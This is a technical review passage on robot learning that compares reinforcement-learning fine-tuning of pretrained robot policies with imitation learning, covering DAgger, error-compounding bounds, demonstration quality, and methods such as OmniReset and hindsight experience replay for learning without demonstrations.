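The small policy practised only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, and the large model did the rest. A person decided when to switch between them during training and judged whether each run had succeeded. Each task took 400 to 1,000 practice runs, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data.

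The hardest task was driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver. It required sub-millimetre alignment, but the tip of the screwdriver was 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a rotation of one degree moved the tip by almost 2 millimetres. Practice raised the success rate from 20% to 65%.

Before practice, the large model plugged in an Ethernet cable reliably but slowly, often approaching the port, backing away and trying again. After practice, the robot pushed the connector in with one smooth movement, and if the connector caught, it pressed and wiggled it. None of the demonstrations showed this wiggle. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than every insertion by the expert operators who had recorded the demonstrations, so the anchor didn't limit it to their speed.

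Xu, Springenberg and colleagues then removed parts of the system, one at a time, on the Ethernet task. Removing the anchor (β = 0) caused the largest drop in performance. The small policy then had to search all possible sequences of 140 numbers, guided only by the critic. Replacing the compressed vector with features from an ordinary image network halved the number of successful insertions in a given time. When the small policy no longer received the proposal as input but the anchor stayed in place, it eventually performed just as well but failed more often during training.

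Even without the anchor, the robot had the large model's description of the scene, its proposals and some initial runs controlled by the large model. The experiment therefore shows the value of staying close to a good policy during practice, not the value of having demonstrations at all. The large model could also already do the task being tested. Staying close to its proposals might help less on the screw task, where it failed 80% of the time.

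HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task, but it faced harder conditions than in its original tests, where it chose 10 actions a second and could move only within a set region. Here it chose 50 a second with no such limit. A 10-second insertion then requires 500 decisions, and the reward has to spread back through all of them. The small policy in *RL Token* planned 10 actions at a time, so it needed only 50 decisions. When Xu, Springenberg and colleagues made their own system choose one action at a time, it couldn't reliably match the large model either, though that version also lost the compressed vector because the large model was too slow to supply it 50 times a second. HIL-SERL's failure may therefore have been due as much to the number of decisions as to its lack of a pretrained policy.

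### Starting at 40%

In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) begin practice only when the starting policy can do the task reasonably well. If a pretrained model can't, they first fine-tune it on demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time or more. They used 10 to 40 demonstrations for each of eight tasks, such as flipping a toy egg with a spatula, potting a pool ball and putting a flower in a bottle.

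During practice, the pretrained model proposes eight short sequences of movements, and a small network makes a limited edit to each one. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest critic value among the eight originals and eight edited versions. A person can take over when necessary. The pretrained model also continues to train with its original imitation objective.

This method depends on the model making some good proposals. If each of the eight proposals at a difficult moment has an independent 40% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 98%. If each has only a 1% chance, that falls to 8%, and the small edits may be too limited to turn a bad proposal into a good one. The critic still has to pick the right proposal, which it learns to do from the robot's successes and failures.

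After practice, the robot succeeded in all 30 test runs on every task. It needed an average of 19.1 minutes of online data (range 14 to 35), not counting the demonstrations or the large model's pretraining. The starting policies already averaged 20.5 successes out of 30, or 68%, and were well above the 40% minimum on most tasks. A perfect score in 30 runs is strong evidence of improvement, but a robot with a true success rate of 90% would still get one about 4% of the time.

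Dong and colleagues compared EXPO-FT with HIL-SERL on four of the tasks. The table shows successes out of 30:

| Task | Pretrained model after imitation | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with more practice | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping an egg | 16 | 13 | – | 30 |
| Picking up a cube | 22 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| Potting a pool ball | 23 | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| Inserting a flower | 14 | 8 | – | 30 |

Luo and colleagues describe HIL-SERL as learning "from scratch", meaning without a pretrained policy for controlling the robot. It still starts with a store of demonstrations and receives corrections. When they tested it with neither, it learned nothing.

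The standard budget for the cube task was about 14 minutes of robot data. HIL-SERL originally trained for 1 to 2.5 hours, though that included pauses and computation. The cube could also start anywhere in the workspace, which made the task harder. With more practice, HIL-SERL went from 0 to 27 successes, so on this task a pretrained starting policy mainly saved practice time. On the pool task, extra practice helped much less, and HIL-SERL still did worse than the pretrained model had before any practice.

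The two systems also differ in other ways. EXPO-FT plans several actions at a time, chooses among candidates and updates its networks more often. To find out which parts mattered, Dong and colleagues ran further tests on the cube task, the egg task or both:

- **No pretraining.** With a randomly initialised model, the robot still reached 30 out of 30, but more slowly.
- **No corrections.** The robot again reached 30 out of 30 after substantially more practice. The same happened when it received half as many corrections.
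- **A frozen large model.** With only the smaller networks learning, the robot didn't reach 30 out of 30 within the same budget.

None of these tests removed the demonstrations. They suggest that pretraining and corrections speed up learning but aren't essential, at least on the one or two tasks tested. They also make it unlikely that pretraining explains all of EXPO-FT's advantage over HIL-SERL.

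Corrections helped much less without a reward. When the same pretrained model only imitated its demonstrations and corrections, its average rose from 20.5 to 22.1 successes out of 30, and its successes on the pool task fell from 23 to 14.

### Hints that stop early

A pretrained model can also help a robot without becoming its starting policy. In Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, a separate, untrained policy learns in simulation, while a pretrained model occasionally suggests which way to move. The robot never carries out the suggestions directly. They affect the new policy only through an extra penalty of

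1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the policy's movement and the suggested one. The penalty is 0 if both point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The size of the movement doesn't matter, so moving three centimetres to the right incurs no penalty when the suggestion was to move one. The method applies the same penalty to rotations.

The pretrained model suggests actions for at most a fifth of the steps. Its suggestions become less frequent as the average reward improves, and stop permanently once the reward has clearly begun to rise. After that, the new policy learns only from the reward.

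The pretrained model succeeded about 40% of the time. Across nine simulated tasks with simplified rewards, policies that received its hints averaged 78.1% success within a fixed amount of practice, compared with 34.2% for PPO, the same learning algorithm without hints. Nearly all the benefit came from the harder tasks. On the easiest version of lifting a cube, PPO reached 88.7% without hints and 91.7% with them. On a harder pick-and-place task, it reached 0% without hints and 65.9% with them, though the second figure is very uncertain because some of the six training runs failed completely.

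Penalising the policy for differences in both the size and the direction of its movements gave an average of only 35.3%, hardly better than using no hints. An imperfect model's hints may be roughly right about direction but wrong about the exact movement, and a penalty on direction alone uses only the more reliable part. Hints from models that succeeded just 10% of the time also sped up learning, so a model used for hints apparently doesn't need to come close to EXPO-FT's 40% standard.

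Moroncelli and colleagues say their method doesn't require demonstrations. The new policy learns without any, but the pretrained model learned from a large collection of them and usually needs further training for each environment. All the practice took place in simulation, with 2 to 38 million steps per task and exact object positions available. On a real arm, the transferred policies succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place runs but only 20% of attempts to stand a peg upright.

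### Pretraining or the algorithm?

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models with the same procedure, using 40 to 200 demonstrations for each of four real-robot tasks. The models' average success rates were 4.0%, 8.8%, 43.4% and 61.4%. Depending on the pretraining, a given number of demonstrations can therefore produce either a useful starting policy or one that almost never succeeds. The two weakest models were designed for much larger sets of demonstrations, so the test doesn't show that they are worse in general.

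Practice then raised the 43.4% model to 75.1%, well above the best model trained only by imitation. A weaker starting policy with practice can therefore beat a stronger one without it. The researchers didn't give the stronger model the same practice, so it might have ended up even better.

The clearest evidence about the learning algorithm comes from a system without a pretrained vision-language-action model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, compared their system with HIL-SERL and with imitation on five real-robot tasks. All three methods had the same 20 demonstrations per task, the same sensors and possible actions, and corrections during training. The table shows success rates over 60 test runs:

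| Task | Imitation with corrections | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL reached a 90% success rate after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, depending on the task. Like HIL-SERL, it stores human data in a memory, but it also uses the data in two other ways. First, it trains a separate value function on successful human runs and runs that a person marked as beyond rescue. ReF-HIL penalises the robot's main critic if it gives the human-like action a lower value than this second function does. Second, it learns which actions are similar to those a person took in each situation. Within this region, which the paper calls a fence, the robot can choose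 the action with the highest critic value. Outside it, the values fall with distance, which steers the robot back inside.

The separate value function mattered more than the fence on the cable task. Removing it cut the success rate from 95.0% to 46.7%, while removing the fence cut it to 76.7%. After about five minutes of practice, the critic's estimates along one successful cable-routing run were wrong by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.648 without the separate value function. Without it, the critic's estimates were reasonable near the end of the task but far too low near the start, much as in Smart and Kaelbling's corridor before value had spread back from the goal.

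These results suggest that the algorithm can matter as much as the amount of demonstration data. The comparison is imperfect because a person corrects each method's mistakes as they happen, so the methods may receive different corrections. Each figure also comes from testing only one trained policy. HIL-SERL had done far better in its creators' tests, which used longer training and settings chosen for their own robots, so its near-total failure here may be partly due to a poor fit with this setup.

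The evidence on human corrections is mixed. HIL-SERL couldn't learn to fit a dashboard part without them, whereas EXPO-FT could learn to pick up a cube and flip an egg without them, given more time. One possible reason is that EXPO-FT's starting policy already succeeded often enough to learn from its own runs. Another is that its tasks were easier than fitting the dashboard part, which requires coordinating two arms. Testing both systems on the same tasks, with and without corrections, would help settle this.

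No experiment here isolates the effect of demonstrations recorded before practice. HIL-SERL's test without them also removed the corrections, and the other real-robot systems always used demonstrations. Even a pretrained model given no demonstrations of a new task would have been trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations of other tasks. A direct test would train HIL-SERL with corrections but no prior demonstrations, or let a pretrained model practise a task for which it had no demonstrations.

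### How long to stay close to the teacher

*RL Token* and *ReF-HIL* seem to conflict on whether to keep penalizing a robot for departing from a demonstrated policy. In *RL Token*, removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty inside the fence on the cable task for any difference from a reference policy learned from human runs. After about 70 minutes, the robot with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and still needed a person's help. Without the penalty, it succeeded 90% of the time and no longer needed help.

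Part of the explanation may be that ReF-HIL's fence always kept the robot near human actions, whereas the version of *RL Token* without an anchor let the robot try any action. The quality of the teacher probably matters too. The large model in *RL Token* was already reliable at plugging in an Ethernet cable, while ReF-HIL's reference policy succeeded in only 65% of its cable-routing runs. The strength of the penalty also differed, and ReF-HIL's result comes from one training run with each version.

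## What can a demonstration teach wrongly, and can practice correct it?

ReF-HIL's reference policy often failed at a task that people had demonstrated to it. A cloned policy can do worse than the people it imitates, partly because each small error changes what the robot sees next. If the policy steers the corridor robot closer to the wall than the driver ever went, it has no examples from that position, so its next command is less reliable and may take the robot further off course.

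### Why errors grow with the length of a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the copy's average probability, over the T steps, of choosing a wrong action in the states the teacher visits.

Until its first mistake, the robot stays in states the teacher visits, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. In the worst case it never recovers and pays 1 for that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

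Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10. Doubling the task's length raises it to 40. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2. Some tasks reach the bound. If all the mistakes fall on an irreversible first step, the robot fails on all T steps with probability Tε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

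1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner clones the recorded actions.
2. The learner runs its own policy, and the teacher labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains and repeats step 2.

The training data now include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Starting from a run that the teacher controls throughout, we can give the learner control of the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each added step increases the expected cost by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Once the learner controls all T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself.

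If the teacher can recover from any mistake with an added loss of 3 (u = 3), the earlier bound of 10 falls to 0.3. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. The Mario expert was a planning program that could label any number of states, but people find it awkward to give steering commands that the robot doesn't follow. The corrections in HIL-SERL serve a similar purpose, but the person takes control of the robot to make them.

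### When plain copying avoids the growth

The T² bound assumes a given error rate and the worst possible spread of errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, looked instead at the chance that the learner disagrees with the teacher anywhere in a run. Two runs that start identically stay identical until the first disagreement. So if the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, this chance is the same along the teacher's runs as along the learner's, and one can measure it directly from the demonstrations.

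The learner's loss is at most this chance times R, the largest total reward a run can earn. The usual cloning penalty, −log π(a | s), keeps the chance small because adding it up over a run gives minus the log of the probability of the run's whole sequence of choices. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues proved that the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

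8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound on the loss doesn't depend directly on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies and a single reward of 1 at the end, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. If every step can earn a reward, the maximum total reward R grows with the length of the task, so the bound grows linearly with length, not quadratically.

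This result requires the teacher's policy to be among the candidates. The learner must also use one rule throughout the task, or at least share most of it between steps. With a separate rule for every step, log |Π| grows with the task's length, and the quadratic growth returns when every step is rewarded. It can also return when the teacher acts partly at random. Under the favourable conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that no method that questions the teacher, including DAgger, can improve the bound's dependence on length for every set of policies.

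In their experiments, the loss didn't grow with length for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complex policy. The teachers were neural networks, and each learner had the same network design as its teacher, which is impossible with a human teacher.

The theorem relies on the learner matching the teacher's actions exactly in most runs. That is possible when the actions are a few buttons, but not when a robot must choose a steering angle that can take any value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of such a task. An error that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

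This growth can happen even in a system that settles down by itself after a nudge. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and behaviour that steadies either one makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the teacher. These are worst cases, and the walker, which also has continuous actions, didn't show such growth.

### Demonstrations that include recoveries

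Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) tested adding random noise to the expert's commands during some demonstrations, which is an easy way to widen the spread. The expert then has to correct small deviations, and the recordings include those corrections.

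On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise sometimes worked better. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, near-optimal copying doesn't require repeated consultation. A perfectly smooth demonstration can therefore be worse training data than a slightly disturbed one, even for a learner that only copies. Smart and Kaelbling's weaving driver helped for a related reason, though their robot also learned from a reward.

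The same analysis supports action chunking, in which the robot carries out a short sequence of movements before looking again. If the arm's motors already hold it steady, reacting less often gives the policy fewer chances to amplify its own errors, but chunking alone isn't enough in an unstable system.

Varying the camera position also helps. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) compared policies trained on the same task from one camera or five. With the larger of two training sets, the single-camera policy succeeded in 54% of runs from the view it was trained on, but only 7% and 5% from two others. The five-camera policy succeeded in between 66% and 77% of runs from all three views, so the extra cameras helped even from that original view.

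Part of the problem is which inputs the policy learns to use, so adding views isn't the only solution. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several policies relied heavily on readings of the robot's own position as a shortcut. Retraining them on images alone recovered much of the performance they lost when those readings were hidden. Tu and colleagues then trained a policy to estimate both which action to take and where the gripper and objects were relative to the camera. On four real-robot tasks, it averaged 68.1% success, against 3.1% for ordinary cloning from a fixed view and 30.6% for the best alternative. The training used extra position labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the demonstrations.

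In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reached the compatible conclusion that policies worked better from new viewpoints when they kept detailed image information and used geometry in the part of the network that chooses actions. These experiments varied noise, cameras and network design, but not the skill of the person demonstrating.

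### A teacher with a different body or more information

People often pick up a plate by its side, which some robot arms can't do. *X-Diffusion* (2025) found that adding unfiltered human demonstrations to robot ones gave little or no benefit, and sometimes did harm, because the robot attempted grasps it couldn't perform. The paper's method trains a classifier to distinguish human movements from robot ones, then adds noise to the human movements and uses them only where the classifier can no longer tell the difference. The robot can then learn the general direction of a reach without learning the details of a human grasp. This method consistently beat both training on robot data alone and unfiltered mixing.

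Practice can also help filter demonstrations, because a robot's own runs are direct evidence of what its body can do. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses this evidence to reduce the influence of demonstrated motions that the robot can't reproduce.

A teacher may also know something that the robot can't see. Suppose an object is behind the left or right door equally often, and the teacher knows which. The robot sees the same two closed doors each time, so the best it can do by copying is to go left half the time. It will pick the wrong door in half its runs, however many demonstrations it gets. *RAIL* (2026) says this gap between robot and teacher disappears if, given what the robot observes, the teacher's action doesn't depend on the extra information.

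DAgger doesn't help here because the teacher's new labels depend on the same hidden information. The robot may need a strategy that the teacher never needs, such as looking behind a door first. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in a grid task. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring squares and goes straight to the goal without turning. The student sees only three squares ahead, so it must keep turning to avoid walking into obstacles. To be useful to the student, the teacher must turn as well, even though this slows its own route.

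### An expert the learner can't imitate

The learner may be unable to represent the teacher's policy even if it sees everything the teacher sees. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied an expert like the one in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, who tells the learner exactly how much future reward each action would bring if the expert took over afterwards. The number of runs and questions to the expert grows only with the square of the task's length and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies if the expert's policy is among them, but the learner may need exponentially many if it isn't.

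Li's proof uses a tree in which one secret sequence of left and right choices leads to a reward of 1. Every other sequence leads to a random room with its own two-way lock, and opening the lock also earns 1. The expert knows how to open every lock, so they can earn the full reward from anywhere. When asked about an early choice, they truthfully answer that left and right are equally good.

The learner can only choose among fixed sequences of choices, so it can't store a different answer for each room. One of these, the secret sequence, would earn as much as the expert, but the expert's early answers don't help the learner identify it. With 20 choices, finding it takes on the order of a million samples or questions, about as many as learning all the locks.

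The exponential saving from such an expert can therefore disappear when the learner can't do what the expert would do next. The tree is an artificial example, but the same thing could happen when a skilled person rates a robot's awkward grasp as fine because they, unlike the robot, could easily recover from it.

### Guessing the teacher's actions

With observation-only demonstrations, a common approach is to train an inverse dynamics model on the robot's own practice and use it to label the teacher's movements. Sun and colleagues pointed out that this model depends on who was acting. By Bayes' rule,

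P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(s′ | s, b) · π(b | s)

where the sum covers every possible action b. The first factor describes the physics and is the same for anyone using the same body. The second is the policy of whoever produced the data.

Suppose that on a slippery floor a gentle left command turns the corridor robot by 10 degrees half the time, and a hard left command does so a quarter of the time. While practicing, the robot uses both equally often. When it then sees a 10-degree turn in a demonstration, its model gives a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or 67%, that the command was gentle. But if the teacher used the hard command 90% of the time, the correct probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.225), or 18%. The robot would label most of these turns wrongly, and more practice with the same mix of commands wouldn't help.

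The problem disappears if each action always produces the same result and no other action produces it. Only one action can then explain the movement, and the policy cancels out of the formula. In other cases, Sun and colleagues conclude that the inferred actions have no general guarantee unless some of the data include the teacher's actions. A learner can avoid inferring the teacher's actions by trying actions itself and comparing their results with the teacher's, as FAIL does.

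### How closely to follow the teacher

A robot that practises with a reward can depart from a faulty demonstration, but early in practice its judgement may be worse than the teacher's. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes methods that balance copying and correction based on how reliable the demonstrations seem.

A small calculation shows why the right balance changes during training. Suppose the teacher always places the gripper 1 centimetre from the best position. The robot's critic also estimates the best position, with a random error that is typically 3 centimetres at first. An anchor makes the robot choose a weighted average of the two. If w is the weight on the critic's estimate, d the teacher's error and e the critic's typical error, the average squared error is

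w²e² + (1 − w)²d²

which is smallest when w = d² / (d² + e²). Here that is 0.1, a strong anchor, and the robot's typical error is 0.95 centimetres instead of 3. Later, practice reduces the critic's error to 0.2 centimetres. With the same anchor, the robot is still 0.90 centimetres off and has kept almost all of the teacher's fault. Without an anchor, it would be only 0.2 centimetres off.

This favours an anchor that fades as the critic improves, like the one Rajeswaran and colleagues used for their simulated hand. A robot with a permanent anchor can still surpass its teacher, as *RL Token* showed with faster insertions, but the anchor penalizes large departures from the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher passes a post on the left and the better route is on the right, a compromise between them hits the post. A robot that explores only near the teacher's route may never try the faster route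 on the other side.

### Which faults practice can find

Practice can correct some copying errors even without a reward. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analysed a learner that uses demonstrations to infer what the teacher might value, and uses practice to learn how its actions change the world. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on how many rewards are plausible, not on how many policies are. This helps when the goal is simple but the behaviour is complicated. But without the task's own reward, the robot can't reliably tell a pointless habit from a necessary step.

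Reward-driven practice is well suited to correcting drift, because the robot's mistakes take it to the states where it needs to learn. Practice can also remove a detour, as it did in Smart and Kaelbling's corridor experiment. But if the teacher squeezes a cup too hard and the reward depends only on where the cup ends up, the robot has no incentive to loosen its grip until a cup breaks.

Other faults remain because the situations that would expose them never come up in practice. If a situation arises in one run in a thousand, there is a 67% chance that 400 practice runs won't include it. Staying close to the expert's behavior can make this worse. Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which one state reveals which policy is correct, but the expert never visits it. A learner that deliberately visits that state can identify the correct policy within a few runs. DAgger doesn't visit it,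 because nothing in the method directs the learner away from the expert's route.

A designer can start practice runs in neglected situations, but the choice of situations matters. Li's analysis divides how often a good policy reaches a state by how often practice starts there. If a good policy passes through a doorway in half its runs and practice starts there once in 200 runs, the ratio is 100, and a small average error in practice can be up to 100 times as large in use. If practice never starts there, the analysis sets no limit on the error.

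Starting practice in situations that never occur in real runs can also do harm. Li gives a two-step example in which a robot has only two candidate policies and learns the last step first. An unreachable practice state makes the two policies score almost equally on that step, so the robot may choose the wrong one. It then picks its first action to suit that choice and ends up with a bad policy, even though the best one was among its candidates.

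## When can a robot learn without being shown?

People can help a robot get its first reward without a demonstration by starting its practice close to the goal, giving it credit for results it reached by accident, rewarding it for finding something new, or scoring its progress at every step. Simulated agents have learned difficult tasks in all of these ways, and some of the resulting policies have worked on real robots. Most of these methods still use human knowledge of the task in another form.

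### Starting practice in many different places

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on six tasks without human demonstrations. The arm had to insert a peg, screw a leg into a table, fit a drawer into a dresser, stack cubes, place a cupcake on a plate and turn a block by pushing it against a wall.

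Their method, OmniReset, needs a person to specify the object to move, where it should end up and the area in which the robot may work. A program then generates four kinds of starting state:

- The object lies somewhere on the table, and the gripper is somewhere else.
- The gripper is at or near a possible grasp, either open or closed.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its final position, and the gripper is touching it.

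To generate states near the goal, the program puts the object in its final position and applies small random forces to dislodge it. It's much easier to knock a peg out of a hole than to put it in, so the program can find these states without a solution to the task.

A robot that starts with the peg almost in the hole can earn the reward with a lucky push. Value then spreads back to states where the gripper holds the peg in the air, and eventually to states where the peg lies on the table. The reverse schedules described earlier took this order from a demonstration. OmniReset draws all four kinds of starting state at random throughout training, and the robot still learned the end of the task first. But some of the starting states must be near the goal. In the 20-choice task, starting at random points would hardly help, because only about one in a million is a single choice away from the reward.

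Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. In the harder version of each task, the object could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 centimetre area. OmniReset consistently reached high success rates. The other methods could often finish the leg task from near the goal but made little progress on the whole task. Those methods also trained from a narrower range of starting states, so the comparison doesn't show that demonstrations are useless. Yin and colleagues expect that adding demonstrations to OmniReset would speed it up.

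The robot found strategies that nobody had specified. It flipped the drawer over repeatedly and pushed it into the dresser without grasping it firmly. It also pressed the table leg against the table to get a better grip.

For three tasks, Yin and colleagues transferred the skill to a real arm. The simulated policy relied on exact object positions, so they recorded 80,000 of its runs and trained a second policy to copy them from camera images. The table shows success rates:

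| Task | Simulated policy with exact positions | Real robot with cameras | Real robot, first try | Policy copied from 100 real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 85% | 22% | 2% |
| Screwing in a leg | 94% | 56% | 44% | 2% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 15% | 6% | 2% |

The real-robot figures come from 41 to 55 runs per task. A run counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could drop the peg and try again. The comparison with 100 real demonstrations is also weak evidence about the value of demonstrations, because the real robot's camera policy had imitated 800 times as many. Those demonstrations came from a policy that had learned without any.

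Much of the guidance that demonstrations would have provided came from the starting states. Some came from the simulator, which provided exact positions and could instantly place the gripper around the object. The reward also helped, because in addition to 1 per step for success, the robot could earn up to 0.1 for having its gripper near the object and another 0.1 for having the object near its goal. Moderate changes to these weights made little difference, but that doesn't show that the robot could have learned without the two smaller rewards.

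### Learning from the wrong result

Hindsight experience replay, which Nair and colleagues combined with demonstrations, can also work without them. It suits tasks with many possible goals, such as pushing a puck to any point on a table. The reward is typically 0 when the puck is at the goal and −1 otherwise. If the puck never reaches the goal in a 50-step run, the robot receives −1 fifty times. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) notes that these rewards give the robot little information about how to adjust its actions.

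Suppose a robot is trying to push a puck to a goal 30 centimetres away and the puck stops after 12. The run failed, but it shows how to push a puck 12 centimetres. The learner therefore stores it twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the robot reached. In the version that *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes, the learner picks a state from later in the same run and recalculates the reward as if that state had been the goal, so the second copy contains a success.

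The policy and the value function both receive the goal as an input, so what the robot learns about reaching 12 centimetres can help it reach 15, and eventually 30. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) calls this an implicit curriculum. Early in training, random movement can reach the substituted goals. As the robot improves, more of them lie close to its intended goals.

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). A simulated arm given only success-or-failure rewards learned to push objects, slide them to a target, and pick them up and place them. The same learning algorithm failed on these tasks without the relabelling. The pick-and-place policy then worked on a physical robot without further training.

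The method has two requirements. First, as *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains, the learner needs a way to test whether a given state satisfies any given goal. This is simple for the position of a puck but hard for a neatly folded shirt. Second, failed attempts have to produce results the robot can learn from. If the gripper never touches the puck, every substituted goal is the puck's starting position, which the robot can reach by doing nothing. In the original pick-and-place experiment, half of the practice runs began with the box already in the gripper.

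The robot can learn to push the puck without a demonstration, but a person still decides that the puck's position is the result that matters. People guide the robot mostly through the reward instead, and for pick-and-place they also guide it through the choice of starting states.

### Rewarding curiosity

A learner can also earn a bonus for finding something new. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) describes two common ways to calculate it. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module trains a model to predict the result of each action and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. Random network distillation trains one neural network to match the output of another, which has fixed random weights. Their outputs differ more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, so the size of the difference can serve as the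 bonus.

An agent can earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places even when a run fails. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, which pushes the agent to look elsewhere. BYOL-Explore used this kind of bonus to learn most of the simulated tasks on which reward-only methods had failed.

A curiosity bonus can reward a robot for finding something new but not useful. Malomgré and Simoens tested simulated walking and swimming bodies that received a reward only when they passed checkpoints and couldn't observe their position along the track. A bonus for resembling states from a few demonstrations worked significantly better than either curiosity bonus, even though the demonstrations contained no actions and only every fifth state. Some of the agents with the demonstration bonus had also practised from demonstrated states beforehand, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the bonus's effect.

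In *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) tested self-directed exploration with and without demonstrations. A simulated six-joint arm had to learn to cast a fishing line so that the hook landed at any chosen point on the water. Each cast depended on 24 numbers, four for each joint.

The self-directed learner set its own targets and favoured areas where its skill was changing. It scored each cast as minus the hook's distance from the target, divided by the target's distance from the starting position, with a minimum of −1. The interest of an area was then

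|total score of older casts − total score of newer casts| / number of casts

where the casts are the most recent ones aimed at that area, split into two halves. If the average score rises from −0.8 over five casts to −0.4 over the next five, the interest is |−4 − (−2)| / 10 = 0.2. An area that the hook never gets near scores −1 every time, so its interest is 0.

A small area that the robot can reach scores the same as an unreachable one until a cast lands close enough to change the score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such areas can take an extremely large number of attempts. This is the sparse-reward problem again, even though the learner no longer depends on an external reward.

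Four learners made 5,000 casts each. The first cast at random, the second explored by itself, the third only varied the latest demonstration, and the fourth explored by itself but received a demonstration every 150 casts, about 33 in all. Each demonstration included the 24 numbers and where the hook landed.

The learner that combined exploration with demonstrations was the most accurate on 129 test targets, but the learners differed more in where they had explored. Random casting and self-directed exploration both missed one region of the water, which the combined learner explored well. The hook lands there only for a very small range of the 24 numbers.

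Nguyen and colleagues selected the demonstrations from earlier runs of random and self-directed exploration, choosing the movements that gave the most repeatable results. No person took part, despite the title. Several of these runs had produced about 70,000 landing points in total, as many as 14 learners would produce with 5,000 casts each. Unguided search had therefore already found every movement that was demonstrated. The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can reduce the searching a robot has to do, but not that the robot could never have found those casts without them.

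Even the learner without demonstrations had some guidance from the design of its actions and internal reward. A person had reduced each cast to 24 numbers and chosen the landing point as the result to learn about.

### Thousands of simulated walkers

Walking is probably the strongest case for learning without demonstrations. Yin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in massively parallel simulation as very successful for walking and navigation, but less so for handling objects.

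One reason is that it's easy to give partial credit for walking. A designer can reward forward speed and penalise falls or jerky movements. A robot that staggers half a step before falling then scores better than one that falls immediately, so the learner can start improving from the first run. Without this dense reward, the standard algorithm that Kang and colleagues tried on a two-legged walker made no progress.

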